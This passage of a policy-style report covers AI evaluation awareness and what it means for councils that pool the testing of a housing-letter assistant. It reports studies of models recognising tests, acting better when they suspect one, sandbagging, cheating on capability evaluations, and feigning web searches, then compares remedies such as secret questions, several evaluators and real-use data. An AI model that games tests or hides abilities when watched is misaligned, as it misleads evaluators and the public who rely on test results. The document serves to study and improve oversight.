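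Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied one stage of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. When the model was given alignment tests, the share of cases in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over that stage, although the stage itself included no alignment tests. o3 has no line of code for this that an inspector could find, as one could in Volkswagen's software.

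### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess a model. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

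Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found a sharper difference at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised OpenAI's private tests about as easily as public ones, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The two studies used different transcripts, and Li and colleagues had to rely on public examples of real use, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

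Asking a model whether it is being tested probably overstates how often it identifies a test unprompted. Researchers can instead read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of runs designed to reveal scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

That method can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. In one of the tests of o3, the share of runs with reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 55 per cent late in the training stage to 3 per cent at release, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or only to stop writing such thoughts down.

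Researchers with access to a model's internals can look there for signs of awareness of being tested. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's pre-release tests, Anthropic says that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Outside evaluators usually can't make this kind of measurement. One of them, Apollo Research, warns in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that awareness increasingly affects tests run without access to the model's internals.

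Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

### Whether behaviour changes

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer than it is. O'Brien says in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models reason about how to respond strategically. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

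Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model stated awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they reason about being in a test, and can take more when researchers suppress that reasoning.

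In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the outside researcher peralice (2026) ran one test that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

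Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's aim changed its results substantially, for the better if the stated aim was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. For example, a model that wrongly thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise obey.

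These findings are compatible with peralice's, because the line about measuring behaviour also hinted at the test's aim. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are safer than their test scores suggest, and outsiders can't check the comparison without its usage logs.

Since the error can go either way, an evaluator can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. The problem is probably most serious in tests of dangerous abilities and misconduct, which often use contrived situations. A test of housing letters can look much more like ordinary work, but even a realistic test may not measure the ability the evaluator intended. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations, so some models may have got results by exploiting the test.

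### Why a shared test is a bigger target

Pooling gives vendors more reason to tune their products to the test. Suppose it costs £50,000 to tune the housing assistant to one test. If each of the 40 councils ran its own test, that tuning would help win one contract worth £20,000 a year, which wouldn't cover the cost in the first year. If the councils shared a test, the same tuning would help win all 40 contracts, worth £800,000 a year.

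A leak also does more damage when councils share a test, because it misleads all 40 at once. A shared test is more likely to leak if more people handle it and write about it, and if the evaluator uses it for every product on the market.

Pooling evaluations need not make models more likely to notice they are being tested, because GPT-5.2 recognised private tests as easily as famous ones. A shared evaluator might make tests harder to recognise, because it could spend more than one council on making them realistic.

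The main remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Leaks and tuning | Evaluation awareness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions, replaced regularly | Helps with both | Little effect | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Several evaluators | Limits the damage | Helps only if some tests look like real use | More money, and results that are harder to compare |
| Data from real use | Helps with both | Probably the most effective | Privacy, and outsiders can't repeat the work |

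### Secret questions and published methods

HTA gets much of its credibility from publishing its methods and evidence, as IQWiG did with the reboxetine study reports. If an AI evaluator keeps its questions secret, a vendor can't point out that the evaluator marked a correct letter wrong, and another team can't repeat the test.

Exam boards keep a paper secret until pupils have sat it, then publish it. An AI evaluator could do the same with its questions, publishing those it retired each year so that others could check its marking. It could publish its scoring rules, its method of choosing letters and some examples from the start, and an outside auditor could inspect the questions still in use. Others could repeat the test only if the vendor still ran the same version of the product.

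Replacing questions gradually also helps reveal leaks. Suppose the assistant gets 95 per cent of 200 old letters right but only 80 per cent of 200 new ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but the new letters may be harder. To find out, the evaluator could give both sets to a model whose training ended before anyone wrote either. If that model does equally well on both, a leak or tuning is the more likely explanation.

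Test questions are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives every question. The evaluator therefore needs a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. Tidler and colleagues describe an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which keeping questions private did not reliably prevent saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate the best models. But a test can also become saturated because models have improved, so this finding doesn't mean that secrecy fails to prevent leaks.

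In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers remove details of specific tests from training data. Evaluators could then publish their methods with less risk that models would learn them in training. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and needs experiments. The filtering would depend on developers' cooperation, and a model with web access could still find the published details during a test.

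### Several evaluators

If several evaluators write their own tests, a vendor can't easily tune to all of them, and a leak of one evaluator's tests doesn't expose the others. Governments already have the institutions for this. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI site, counts 11 jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar testing bodies.

Several full evaluations would use up much of the saving from pooling. Their results would also be harder to compare, since a difference between two scores could come from the tests instead of the product. It would be cheaper for one shared body to hire two or three teams to write separate questions to a common specification. The councils would still get one report, and a large disagreement between the teams' results would be a reason not to rely on the average. But if every team writes exam-style questions,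 a model may recognise all of them as tests.

### Data from real use

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions from cars in ordinary use, and AI evaluators can similarly base their tests on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed the model's last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as of real ones.

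When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release, the method also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. Using deliberately difficult prompts gave the correct direction in only seven. But one form of deception, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than the method predicted. The method is also unsuited to very rare failures, since a million conversations will probably not include one that happens once in ten million.

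Privacy limits what evaluators can learn this way. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out most business traffic, including requests from software built on its models, so the councils would learn little from the main study about a product like the housing assistant. Outsiders can't repeat the work because only OpenAI has the logs.

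In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss a partial substitute, public chat records. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. In 64 per cent of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Their estimates of how often models misbehaved were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

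The councils hold the real letters, so they can audit letters from live use and also replay old cases through each new version. If an officer picks the letters at random after the assistant has drafted them, the assistant has no information while drafting about which ones will be checked. If the councils share only the counts, outsiders have to trust the councils' marking unless an auditor may reread a sample.

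Live audits can't replace tests of dangerous abilities, because nobody should wait for a real cyberattack to find out whether a model can carry one out. To test for these abilities, evaluators still need secret tests and access to the model's internals. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.
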